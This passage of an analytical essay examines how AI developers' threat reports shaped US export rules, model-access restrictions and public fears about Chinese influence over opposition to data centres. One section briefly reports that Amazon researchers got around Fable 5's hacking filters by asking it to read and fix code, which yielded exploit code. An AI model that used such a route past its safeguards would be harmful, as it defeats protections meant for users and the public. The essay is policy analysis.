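| Unpublished list, reported in June | Officials approved it on other grounds | No | None; approval came first |
| Agencies' advisory, September | Yes | No | Some wording; much other information |
| Interim chip rule, November | Not about copying | Yes | None known |
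| House report, November | Yes, two committee chairmen | No | Cites an unnamed developer and the advisory |
| Entity List additions, November | Not about copying | Yes | None; the inquiry began in 2024 |

Officials accepted the companies' claim in documents that changed no trade rule, and the rules they did change concerned chips. The reports therefore don't meet the third condition for distillation as far as export controls go. Floyd would count smaller changes. Diplomats warned foreign governments and three agencies issued an advisory, both citing the threat of distillation as the reason. Under Floyd's definition, that may be a completed securitization, but it is a much smaller result than a new export control and could easily be part of ordinary diplomacy and police work.

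Other causes explain the direction of policy well. The chip controls accustomed Washington to treating Chinese AI as a matter of computing power and national security, and gave it the apparatus to act. The release of R1 turned DeepSeek, then unfamiliar, into a political problem in a week. The AI Action Plan committed the administration to enforcement before the distillation reports existed. None of these explains why officials began to focus on fraudulent accounts and resellers in the spring of 2026. The companies' reports explain that much better. Just Security remarked after the April measures that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted laboratories. Without those disclosures, Congress would probably still have had bills against DeepSeek, but H.R. 8283 would likely have taken a different form.

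Classified intelligence is the hardest rival explanation to assess. It could account for the memorandum, the advisory and the accusation against Moonshot, but the people who know won't say. The intelligence and the companies' reports may also be connected. The agencies may have started looking because companies complained, or the companies may have known where to look because an agency tipped them off, and the public documents would be the same either way.

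Trade bargaining best explains the suspended rule on subsidiaries, the H200 decision and the unpublished list, none of which fits the idea that company warnings were driving policy. An administration that believed every word of Anthropic's post might still have kept DeepSeek off the list in return for calm, or for rare earths, which American factories need and China can withhold. Just Security's March article recognised withholding rare earths as the more serious form of Chinese retaliation. Acceptance by officials is therefore a weaker condition than it looks, because they can believe in a threat and still decide that something else matters more.

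American export law still treats distillation much as it did before the reports. The exception is a licence requirement on Anthropic's own Mythos and Fable, which Mills (2026) describes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. An Entity List notice with copying as its stated ground would change this assessment. Under H.R. 8283, it would be harder to show that a published report had helped cause such a notice, because companies could send their evidence to the Commerce Department in confidence and would have less need to publish it.

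## Did the reports change who may use the models?

The licence requirement on Mythos and Fable lasted only 18 days, in June 2026, but for the first two weeks no customer anywhere could use either model. No published account of the decision names a threat report as the cause. The reports are more clearly connected to the companies' own rules about who may use their models. These rules attract less attention, but companies can set them without an official's consent, and they tend to last longer.

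### Countries and owners

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused any firm elsewhere that is more than half owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region. A software firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent company would therefore lose access, even if all its staff and customers were Singaporean. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that Russia, North Korea and Iran were already off limits.

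*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies Anthropic's restrictions by citing Chinese law, which can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services wherever it operates. It adds that such companies could use Claude to build tools for foreign armies or to distil Anthropic's models. It cites no case from Anthropic's threat reports, although the company had published a collection the month before. Anthropic's reports on GTG-1002 and on distillation came later, so they can't have caused the restrictions. If anything, the restrictions shaped the reports, because Anthropic's February post on distillation lists breaching its regional restrictions among the laboratories' offences.

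A firm can lose access under this rule without doing anything suspicious. The announcement offers no appeal, so the firm can regain access only by changing owners. The rule has also excluded firms that obey it much more effectively than the laboratories it was partly meant for. According to Anthropic, one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges came at least eight months after the rule. The rule does give Anthropic a simple ground for closing such accounts, because the company doesn't have to prove why a Chinese laboratory wanted the answers.

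### Checks on users

The February post is the clearest example of a report announcing a restriction and explaining why. Anthropic wrote that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Under Floyd's definition, this could count as a completed securitization with no government involved.

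The published report probably didn't cause the change, though. Anthropic's investigators had found the fraudulent accounts before anyone wrote the post, and the company could have tightened its checks without telling the public. The same is true of most bans and new filters described in threat reports. Publication matters more for restrictions that customers must tolerate or other developers must copy, because they need a reason to do so.

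Anthropic also asks some users to prove who they are, when they want certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes has to take a live selfie. An organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number. Photocopies, student cards and driving licences stored on a phone don't count. A user whose document fails can try again and then write to the company, and anyone who thinks a ban was a mistake can send an appeal form to Anthropic's Safeguards team. OpenAI runs similar checks, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells users that it can't make exceptions.

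These are ordinary precautions, much like those banks require. They will stop a casual fraudster but also a student without a passport, while a laboratory that buys access through resellers may never see the request.

### Programmes for trusted users

A trusted-access programme gives vetted users abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. The best known is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with 12 American technology and financial firms. Anthropic gave them its Mythos model so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before criminals found them. About 40 more American software companies followed, and in early June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic limited access because of what Mythos could do, not because it had caught anyone misusing it.

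Anthropic used the cases in its September 2026 threat report to argue that only users it has checked should get its strongest biological capabilities. The argument has some merit, because a filter that examines only the question can't tell whether it came from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme.

But the cases don't show how many honest scientists such a programme would shut out. A virologist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude would presumably fail the check whatever the work was for, and so might one at a small institute that nobody at Anthropic has heard of. The cases support having a check but provide very little evidence about how strict it should be, and a selection of alarming examples may lead readers to underestimate the harm a strict one would do.

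### The order of 2 June

Before the government restricted access, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer could let the government examine a very capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, with the help of a classified test of their hacking ability, and officials would help choose the partners. The order also stated that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

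Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong filters against hacking and was for general use, while Mythos went only to Glasswing partners. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a July policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said the voluntary regime "appeared to collapse" because Anthropic had released Fable without submitting to the testing period. This is misleading. Agencies had until the start of August to design the arrangement, so there was no testing period yet to submit to. Anthropic said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had known the date and not objected.

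### The directive of 12 June

Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable that week, and its researchers found a way around some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Other accounts make the disclosure sound less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its views on the model. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

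An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule applied inside and outside the United States, and to Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

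Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationality that evening, so it switched off both models for everyone by about ten o'clock. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the matter a misunderstanding and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

The flaw seems to have been narrow. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the errors. Fable found a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom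 Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Sacks, however, described the flaw as far more serious and spoke of a working "cyber weapon".

### Why officials acted

Amazon's warning explains the directive's timing very well, but its scope less well. Sacks referred to the warning, and Anthropic later put it at the start of its timeline. However, the flaw was in Fable's filters, and Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer filters to bypass and was available only to selected partners.

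An earlier dispute over those partners helps explain this. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company then told them it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* says the White House had the firm's access revoked days before the directive. SK Telecom denied having ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

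*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the motive for the limits. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the flaw and the controls, and a person close to the company told Wired that the letter mentions neither China nor SK Telecom. Anthropic was also in court against the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive, but Sacks denied that it was connected to the dispute.

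Most likely, Amazon's warning triggered a decision that distrust over the partner list had already made easier. The feud with the Pentagon probably contributed, though nobody outside the administration can tell how much.

Amazon described what a user could do with Fable, and Anthropic's warnings about Mythos described what the model itself could do. Neither account involved a known attacker or a victim, as a threat report would. So although the directive is the strongest and most unusual government measure in this subject, it does not count as an effect of the threat reports.

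The reports could have affected access through export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export. A person who sends Claude a question uses the model remotely and never receives it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might respond by pointing to distillation. If foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, letting them ask comes close to giving them the model. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories extract abilities this way.

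The essay finds this argument weak because export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in America the finished form of a program as a release of technology, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer it with much effort. Lutnick didn't make the argument in his letter either. Still, a company that publishes evidence that access leaks capability should expect that a government lawyer may quote it.

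### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Three days later, Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

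Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. It added that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the 18 days added little safety.

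Besides a filter, the government gained Anthropic's promise of earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work beside government testers, and a large amount of computing power for official research. Anthropic will also show officials its threat reports before publishing them, but it did not say whether officials may ask for changes. Even if they never do, seeing the reports early will make it harder to trace a report's influence, because a government statement that resembles the report may now come out first.

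### Losing control of a warning

On 10 June, two days before the directive, Amodei published an essay calling for binding rules on the most capable models. He wrote that if a model failed to meet high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed". Yann LeCun, one of Amodei's most persistent critics, blamed the directive on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

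That is unfair to what Amodei had asked for. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amodei's essay called for assessment by third parties and for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Officials acted on the danger but left out the procedure. In Floyd's terms, Amodei had made a securitizing request, and the person who makes a request doesn't choose the measure. Jassy had a similar experience. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, but the directive applied only to the company in which Amazon had invested.

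Anthropic's earlier warnings also made its defence harder. It had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, and now had to persuade officials within hours that a filtered version was safe and that a hole in the filter was trivial. The warning and the reassurances can both be true, but the reassurances sound like excuses to anyone who took the warning seriously. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". The public knew that bar mainly from Anthropic's announcements. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a laboratory which withholds a model because it is too dangerous has already conceded the main premise for state control.

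Silence might not have protected the company. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos itself, so the government did not depend on Anthropic's word for what the model could do. Mythos 5's break-ins during security tests also showed that the alarm had some basis. But the episode has given companies some reason to keep quiet about flaws they find in their own models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government.

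### RUSI's three criticisms

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, applies securitization theory to these events. Hurel accepts that powerful models deserve attention from security officials, but she objects that a small group now decides who may use them, on terms that outsiders can't see. She expects three consequences.

The first is fragmentation. Each developer has its own tiers of access, and some security researchers don't know what access they have or how far they may test a model. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model under a published law, whereas the American order relies on a classified threshold. The independent testers who are supposed to check the models' safety have no agreed definition of "adequate" access.

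The second is exclusion. Allied governments and companies lost access to Mythos overnight, and Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Hurel expects such countries to build their own models or turn to open ones, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A restriction meant to protect America's lead could push customers towards its main rival, China. Such a shift is plausible, but 18 days is a short time to change a national strategy, and several of the projects Hurel lists began before June.

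Hurel's third consequence is capture, meaning that governments can shape what a company offers when each company bargains alone. A firm that the Pentagon has just called a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Giving the government early access may also win a company contracts that its competitors don't get. Of the three criticisms, this one best fits the settlement of 30 June, because Anthropic made its promises while its most valuable product depended on the other side's goodwill. But Anthropic also proposed applying the same rules to every developer, and it is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of safeguard flaws.

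Tiered access is still better than the alternatives in most cases. If everyone gets the same model, the developer must either weaken it for the defenders who need it most or give criminals its full capabilities. Hurel sees reasonable grounds for giving vetted experts stronger models, with fewer safeguards, in a controlled setting. OpenAI was already releasing models in stages in 2019, when the worry was propaganda from GPT-2.

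She wants developers and governments to publish the criteria, agree on what each level of access includes, and limit its scope and duration. She asks, for instance, whether a security review needs 30 days or whether that was only the figure the parties could agree on. She answers the objection that standards take years by saying that they could begin with a shared vocabulary and a few minimum disclosures. I would add an appeal to someone other than the company or agency that made the decision, which would have been useful to both SK Telecom and the student without a passport.

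### Beijing considers its own controls

On 7 July, a week after Lutnick withdrew the American controls, Reuters reported that China was considering export controls on Chinese models. According to the FDD brief, the Commerce Ministry had discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Weaker models would need a simple licence, and stronger ones would face closer monitoring. Officials also discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. American companies accuse Alibaba and Zhipu of the same practice.

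The timing suggests imitation, but China also had its own reasons. FDD attributes the discussions to growing concern about what the country's models could do in a cyberattack, and Beijing had already tightened its rules on exports and foreign investment in June. In September, an American developer still described Zhipu's newest model as free to download, so any controls had not ended such releases by then. Controls would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Lutnick's directive took effect in an evening because Fable and Mythos ran on computers that Anthropic could switch off or have switched off.

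## Do the reports change what the public fears?

Officials can restrict a model without asking the public, but restrictions are easier to defend when people are already worried. OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese propaganda about data centres is the easiest threat report to trace in public debate, because politicians were already arguing about the subject and pollsters were asking about it.

### What OpenAI found

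OpenAI named the campaign against data centres "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans, had ChatGPT produce short comments and comic strips about rising electricity bills, and posted them on X with links to real news stories. The same accounts also asked ChatGPT for insults to post at Chinese dissidents. The tariff campaign was connected to fake accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

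OpenAI reported "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity" for the data-centre campaign, but it thought the targeting of AI infrastructure mattered anyway and pointed to a precedent. In 2022, fake accounts linked to China attacked Lynas, a rare-earths company planning a plant in Texas, and then two other mining firms. China had made rare earths a priority in its five-year plan the year before, as it was now doing with AI. The parallel is reasonable evidence of what Beijing might want, but little evidence of what such campaigns achieve, because OpenAI didn't say whether the earlier ones had done any damage.

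### The headlines

An accurate headline would have described the campaign as an attempt and, if there was room, mentioned that it failed. Engadget's *OpenAI says fake accounts from China tried to turn Americans against data centres* (Moon, 2026) described the attempt. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) covered both, adding in brackets that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". TechSpot's headline, *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026), included the detail that the campaign had used "facts that happen to be true".

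Other headlines implied that the attempt had succeeded. Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), is stronger than the story's opening sentence, in which the accounts only "sought to stir up" opposition. The South China Morning Post ran a Reuters story under the headline *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026). BGR, a technology site, went further with *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers* (Hawkins, 2026). The worst was SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, which attributes to OpenAI nearly the opposite of what the company had found.

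Four of these seven headlines imply that the campaign worked. Seven headlines are not a proper sample, and a longer search might give a different proportion. But on the first page of its report, OpenAI had noted the campaign's lack of effect, and Ben Nimmo had repeated this to reporters, so the exaggeration came mostly from editors. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have come to believe, wrongly, that the campaign worked, even though the report was accurate.

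### What politicians did with it

The theory that China was behind the opposition to data centres had reached Washington before OpenAI published its report. In May the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said the opposition was "not organic and local", according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story. That month the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which lobbies for cryptocurrency, claimed that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and left-wing American groups were working together against data centres. Several of the groups it named denied having Chinese funding.

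On 4 June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the administration to investigate, saying there was "strong evidence" of foreign influence (E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*). That afternoon, Trump rejected the idea that China was responsible, saying "they do things to us, and we do things to them" (Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026)).

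The industry's evidence at that point was poor. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) printed examples that pro-AI groups had collected, but the accounts behind them were in South Asia, Africa, Poland and Bangladesh, and none was in China. OpenAI's report, published five days later, was much better evidence because it was based on what the operators had typed.

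John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, responded on the day of publication in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), a fairly careful statement. It says there are "legitimate questions about data centers" and quotes OpenAI as having found "no authentic engagement", which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's own wording. Moolenaar also promised to keep investigating.

Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate on the same day, but he relied on the Bitcoin Policy Institute and did not mention OpenAI. His letter is about foreign money reaching American non-profits, while OpenAI had described fake accounts run from China. Proof of the fake accounts does not establish that the payments were made, but the two accusations soon appeared together. FDD cited both OpenAI and Cotton in its brief of 15 June. It recommended sanctions on Chinese propaganda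 contractors and the officials who hire them, and suggested visa restrictions and tighter export controls. It left out OpenAI's finding that the posts, which included cartoons about electricity bills, had hardly any reach.

### The same campaign again in August

On 27 August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* quoted his conclusion that "no real humans saw these posts". That slightly overstates the evidence, since people can read a post without liking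 or sharing it, and there may have been other posts without the hashtag. But 90 such posts are unlikely to have changed many minds.

Linvill also recognised some of the posts from OpenAI's report. X's announcement therefore supports OpenAI's claim that the campaign existed, but anyone who read both stories could have mistaken one small campaign for two. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by the time TNW wrote about it, so news of the campaign almost certainly reached far more Americans than the campaign itself.

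Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), published the next morning, contradicted its own headline by calling organic opposition "very real". An entry in a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was no better. *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), written at least partly by an AI model, classified the harm as "realized, not just potential" because the accounts were posting and "influencing narratives". Renée DiResta complained in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts to 200,000.

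Trump also changed his explanation for opposition to data centres. On 31 August he told communities that the only reason to refuse them was wanting to be "backwards and poor" (Axios' *Let data reign* (2026)), but by the next day he was blaming China (The Star's *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (2026)). OpenAI's report was nearly three months old by then. X's announcement, four days earlier, is a likelier prompt, and the midterm elections were nine weeks away. In Alabama, Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor, was also complaining about "negative propaganda from China" (Alabama Daily News (2026)).

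But the claim did not persuade every Republican. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had spent August halting data-centre projects. He agreed that China was trying to influence the debate but said his decision came from listening to Texans and had nothing to do with China.

### The opposition came first

Public opinion turned against data centres well before June. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* tracks the change among voters over a year. Jones (2026), in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that 48 per cent of Americans strongly opposed having one nearby. In a poll released in early June by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, most respondents supported a national halt to construction and held data centres largely responsible for rising electricity prices. Masley (2026) gives the exact shares in *I'm very skeptical that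 China has played a meaningful role*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* compares opposition in the spring of 2026 with opposition in the weeks just after OpenAI's report.

| Date | Pollster | Where the data centres would be | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | Across the country | 65% | 14% |
| December 2025 | Change Research | Across the country | 45% | 42% |
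| February and March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Respondent's area | 21% | 49% |
| March 2026 | Gallup | Respondent's area | 27% | 71% |
| April 2026 | Change Research | Across the country | 36% | 53% |
| May 2026 | Heatmap | Near the respondent | 21% | 71% |
| June and July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Respondent's area | 14% | 61% |

The pollsters asked different questions, so each pollster's results are comparable only with its own from other dates. Annenberg let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and a quarter did so in the summer. This probably explains why it found less opposition than Gallup did. A Harvard and MIT poll that Axios cited in June found 40 per cent in support and 32 per cent opposed.

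In Change Research's polls, opposition rose by 39 points between March 2025 and April 2026. About 70 per cent of that rise, 28 points, came by December, before any of the posts that Linvill recovered, so the posts can't have caused that part. They had so few readers that they are very unlikely to have caused much of the rest. The theory that the campaign drove the backlash therefore fails a hoop test.

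China could have run earlier campaigns that nobody noticed, but the analytics company Graphika, which had followed the online debate for a year, told WIRED that American users were leading it. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports two exceptions: a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may simply have been trying to earn money. Linvill could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but he saw no need for them when so many real people were already angry.

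The policy research agency Public First surveyed 15 countries and found the least support in the United States, where 26 per cent wanted more data centres, compared with about a third in Britain, Germany and France and 74 per cent in Nigeria (TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds*). This alone could fit either explanation, because China has more reason to stir up Americans than Nigerians. The timing of the American polls is better evidence, since Change Research noted that opinion shifted as large building projects became visible and local hearings brought the subject into the news.

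### Does the accusation make it harder to complain?

OpenAI called the argument over data centres "a legitimate debate" and wrote that foreign operations often attach themselves to "sincerely held beliefs". Its report gives no grounds for dismissing anyone who opposes a data centre. Some people who used the report, or made similar claims, were less careful. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that Senator Bernie Sanders's efforts on AI, which included taking advice from Chinese experts, looked "even more reprehensible" given China's covert activity (*How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*). It conceded two sentences later that the activity seemed to have had little effect. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace called talk of foreign influence the old complaint about "outside agitators", and a columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mocked the idea that opponents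 of data centres must have been "brainwashed by Chinese communist spies".

The clearest case of a personal accusation comes from Utah, where Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor, wanted to build a data centre about twice the size of Manhattan. He said he had found two "cells" working against it for the Chinese government, and he named current and former staff. One of the alleged cells was Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit with a revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had been for a decade. It denied the claim, made a fundraising video featuring a hammer and sickle, and sued on behalf of five residents who said nobody had properly consulted them. O'Leary later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size. He made the accusation without help from OpenAI, and it did not silence its targets.

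An organisation with a lawyer can laugh off the accusation more easily than a farmer who might have to defend his loyalty at a council meeting. National polls can't show whether people like him have gone quiet, because someone who avoids speaking in public can still tell a pollster what they think in private. The polls do show that opposition kept growing. Annenberg began its summer survey six days after OpenAI published, and opposition was 12 points higher than in the spring. TNW counted protests in 42 states by July and more than 500 local moratoriums by August. If the accusation deterred anyone, it did not slow the movement as a whole.

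The reports may do more harm to the quality of the argument. There is evidence on both sides of whether data centres raise household bills. An article in The Daily Wire cited a study by the Institute for Energy Research that found no statistical link across the 50 states, and said prices had risen by 20 per cent in a decade in states with high growth and by almost 40 per cent in those with low growth. That finding deserves an answer, and one possible answer is that companies build where power is cheap and plentiful. The article then turned to a warning that Beijing wanted to persuade Americans to give up on data centres, which has no bearing on whether bills have gone up. The Chinese accounts linked to stories about a real auction in which the price of generating capacity hit its cap, and the links did not make those stories any less true.

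DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at Stanford, compares this with the mistake some on the left made after 2016, when they blamed "Russian bots" for genuine disagreement. Her rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". She and her colleagues examined six Chinese and Iranian networks that had posted 705,864 tweets aimed at the 2022 midterm elections, and found that 84 per cent of the tweets got no likes. She still thinks failed campaigns are worth removing, because fake accounts that survive can build credibility. Critics who dismiss every such report as industry propaganda would make the opposite mistake, and might miss a campaign that worked.

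### What experiments and polls suggest

Political scientists have tested how people react to news of cyberattacks, but not how they react to reports from AI companies. In "Cyberattacks, Cyber Threats, and Attitudes toward Cybersecurity Policies" (2021), Keren Snider, Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of attacks on national infrastructure. Seeing the reports increased support for strict cybersecurity rules by making people feel more threatened. In "Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation", Shandler and other colleagues showed similar reports to about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only reports of attacks that killed people produced strong support for striking back, and anger explained that support better than fear did.

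AI companies' threat reports are written documents, mostly about theft, fraud and propaganda. If these results carry over, the reports should increase support for regulation more than support for retaliation, and their effect should be weaker than that of a television report about a burning power station.

Naming a foreign state can also divide people. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found in "Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention" (2020) that Americans condemned foreign meddling in elections more strongly when it helped the other party. Data centres have opponents in both parties, but Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that support had fallen most among Democrats. A claim that China is behind the opposition might therefore appeal mainly to people who already support data centres.

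Americans worry about China's role in data storage, but that doesn't make them want data centres nearby. In a poll for the Rainey Center's *Domestic Energy and Data Centers*, 77 per cent of voters called American data held in Chinese data centres an extremely or very important security threat. A Center Square poll in early June asked voters to choose between two statements, a crude choice because a person can believe both. Fifty-four per cent said data centres were not worth the strain on local power and water, while 29 per cent said building more was important for national security and competition with China (Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026)).

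Connecting data centres to AI may make them less popular. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*, 54 per cent of Republican voters supported data centres for banking and 46 per cent supported them for AI. Among the youngest Americans, support was 41 per cent for banking and 31 per cent for AI. A company that defends its data centres as essential to winning an AI race therefore emphasises the less popular use.

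Hostility to China also did not grow during the first year of threat reports. The Pew Research Center found in the spring of 2025 that 77 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, down from 81 per cent a year earlier, and that the share who called it an enemy had dropped from 42 to 33 per cent. Views might have softened more without the reports, but any effect on national opinion was too small to reverse the trend. More recently, Annenberg found that Americans' expectations of how AI would affect the country, and their opinions on regulating it, were essentially the same in the summer of 2026 as in March, despite three months of warnings about its misuse.

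### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested how an AI company's threat report affects people who read it or read about it. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* already includes randomised experiments on attitudes to data centres, one of which compares them with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. A similar test of OpenAI's report would not be hard to run, using five versions of a short news story.

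| Version | What people read | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A story about something else | The starting point |
| Facts only | Fake accounts posted about data centres and had no visible effect; nobody knows who ran them | The effect of the campaign itself |
| China named | The same, with the operators probably in China | The effect of attribution |
| Infrastructure | The same, plus the claim that AI infrastructure is a foundation of American leadership | The effect of the security argument |
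| No caveat | The same, without the statement that the campaign had no visible effect | The effect of careless reporting |

Apart from the control, each version differs from the one above it by a single element, so comparing neighbouring groups would show that element's effect. Afterwards, participants would say how threatening they found China, how much of the opposition to data centres they thought was foreign, and whether they supported tighter export controls. To test whether the story discourages complaints, the researchers could offer participants a real petition about a local data centre and count how many signed it with their own names.

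The sample would have to be large. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, when about a share p of people agree with a statement, each group needs roughly

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

people. If half of them agree and the difference is five percentage points, that comes to 1,570 per group, or 7,850 in all. A survey in July by the University of Virginia had 1,991 respondents. Divided into four groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect only differences of about nine points, and a threat report about posts that nobody read may well have a smaller effect than that.

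Asking the same people again two weeks later would show whether the effect lasted, and putting a university's name on half of the stories would show how much of the effect depends on the source. The results would still apply only to people who had been made to read the story. If the story shifted its readers' opinions by five points and one in ten Americans read it, national opinion would shift by half a point.

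## When is security language justified, and do the companies' interests matter?

A survey experiment could show whether OpenAI's report alarms people, but not whether they should be alarmed. Securitization scholars seldom help answer that second question, because many of them study how claims of danger work and set aside whether the danger is real. Threat analysts assess whether it is real, but they often don't consider what effect their words will have once a senator quotes them. Anyone deciding whether to support an export control needs to know both whether the danger is real and what effect the claim will have.

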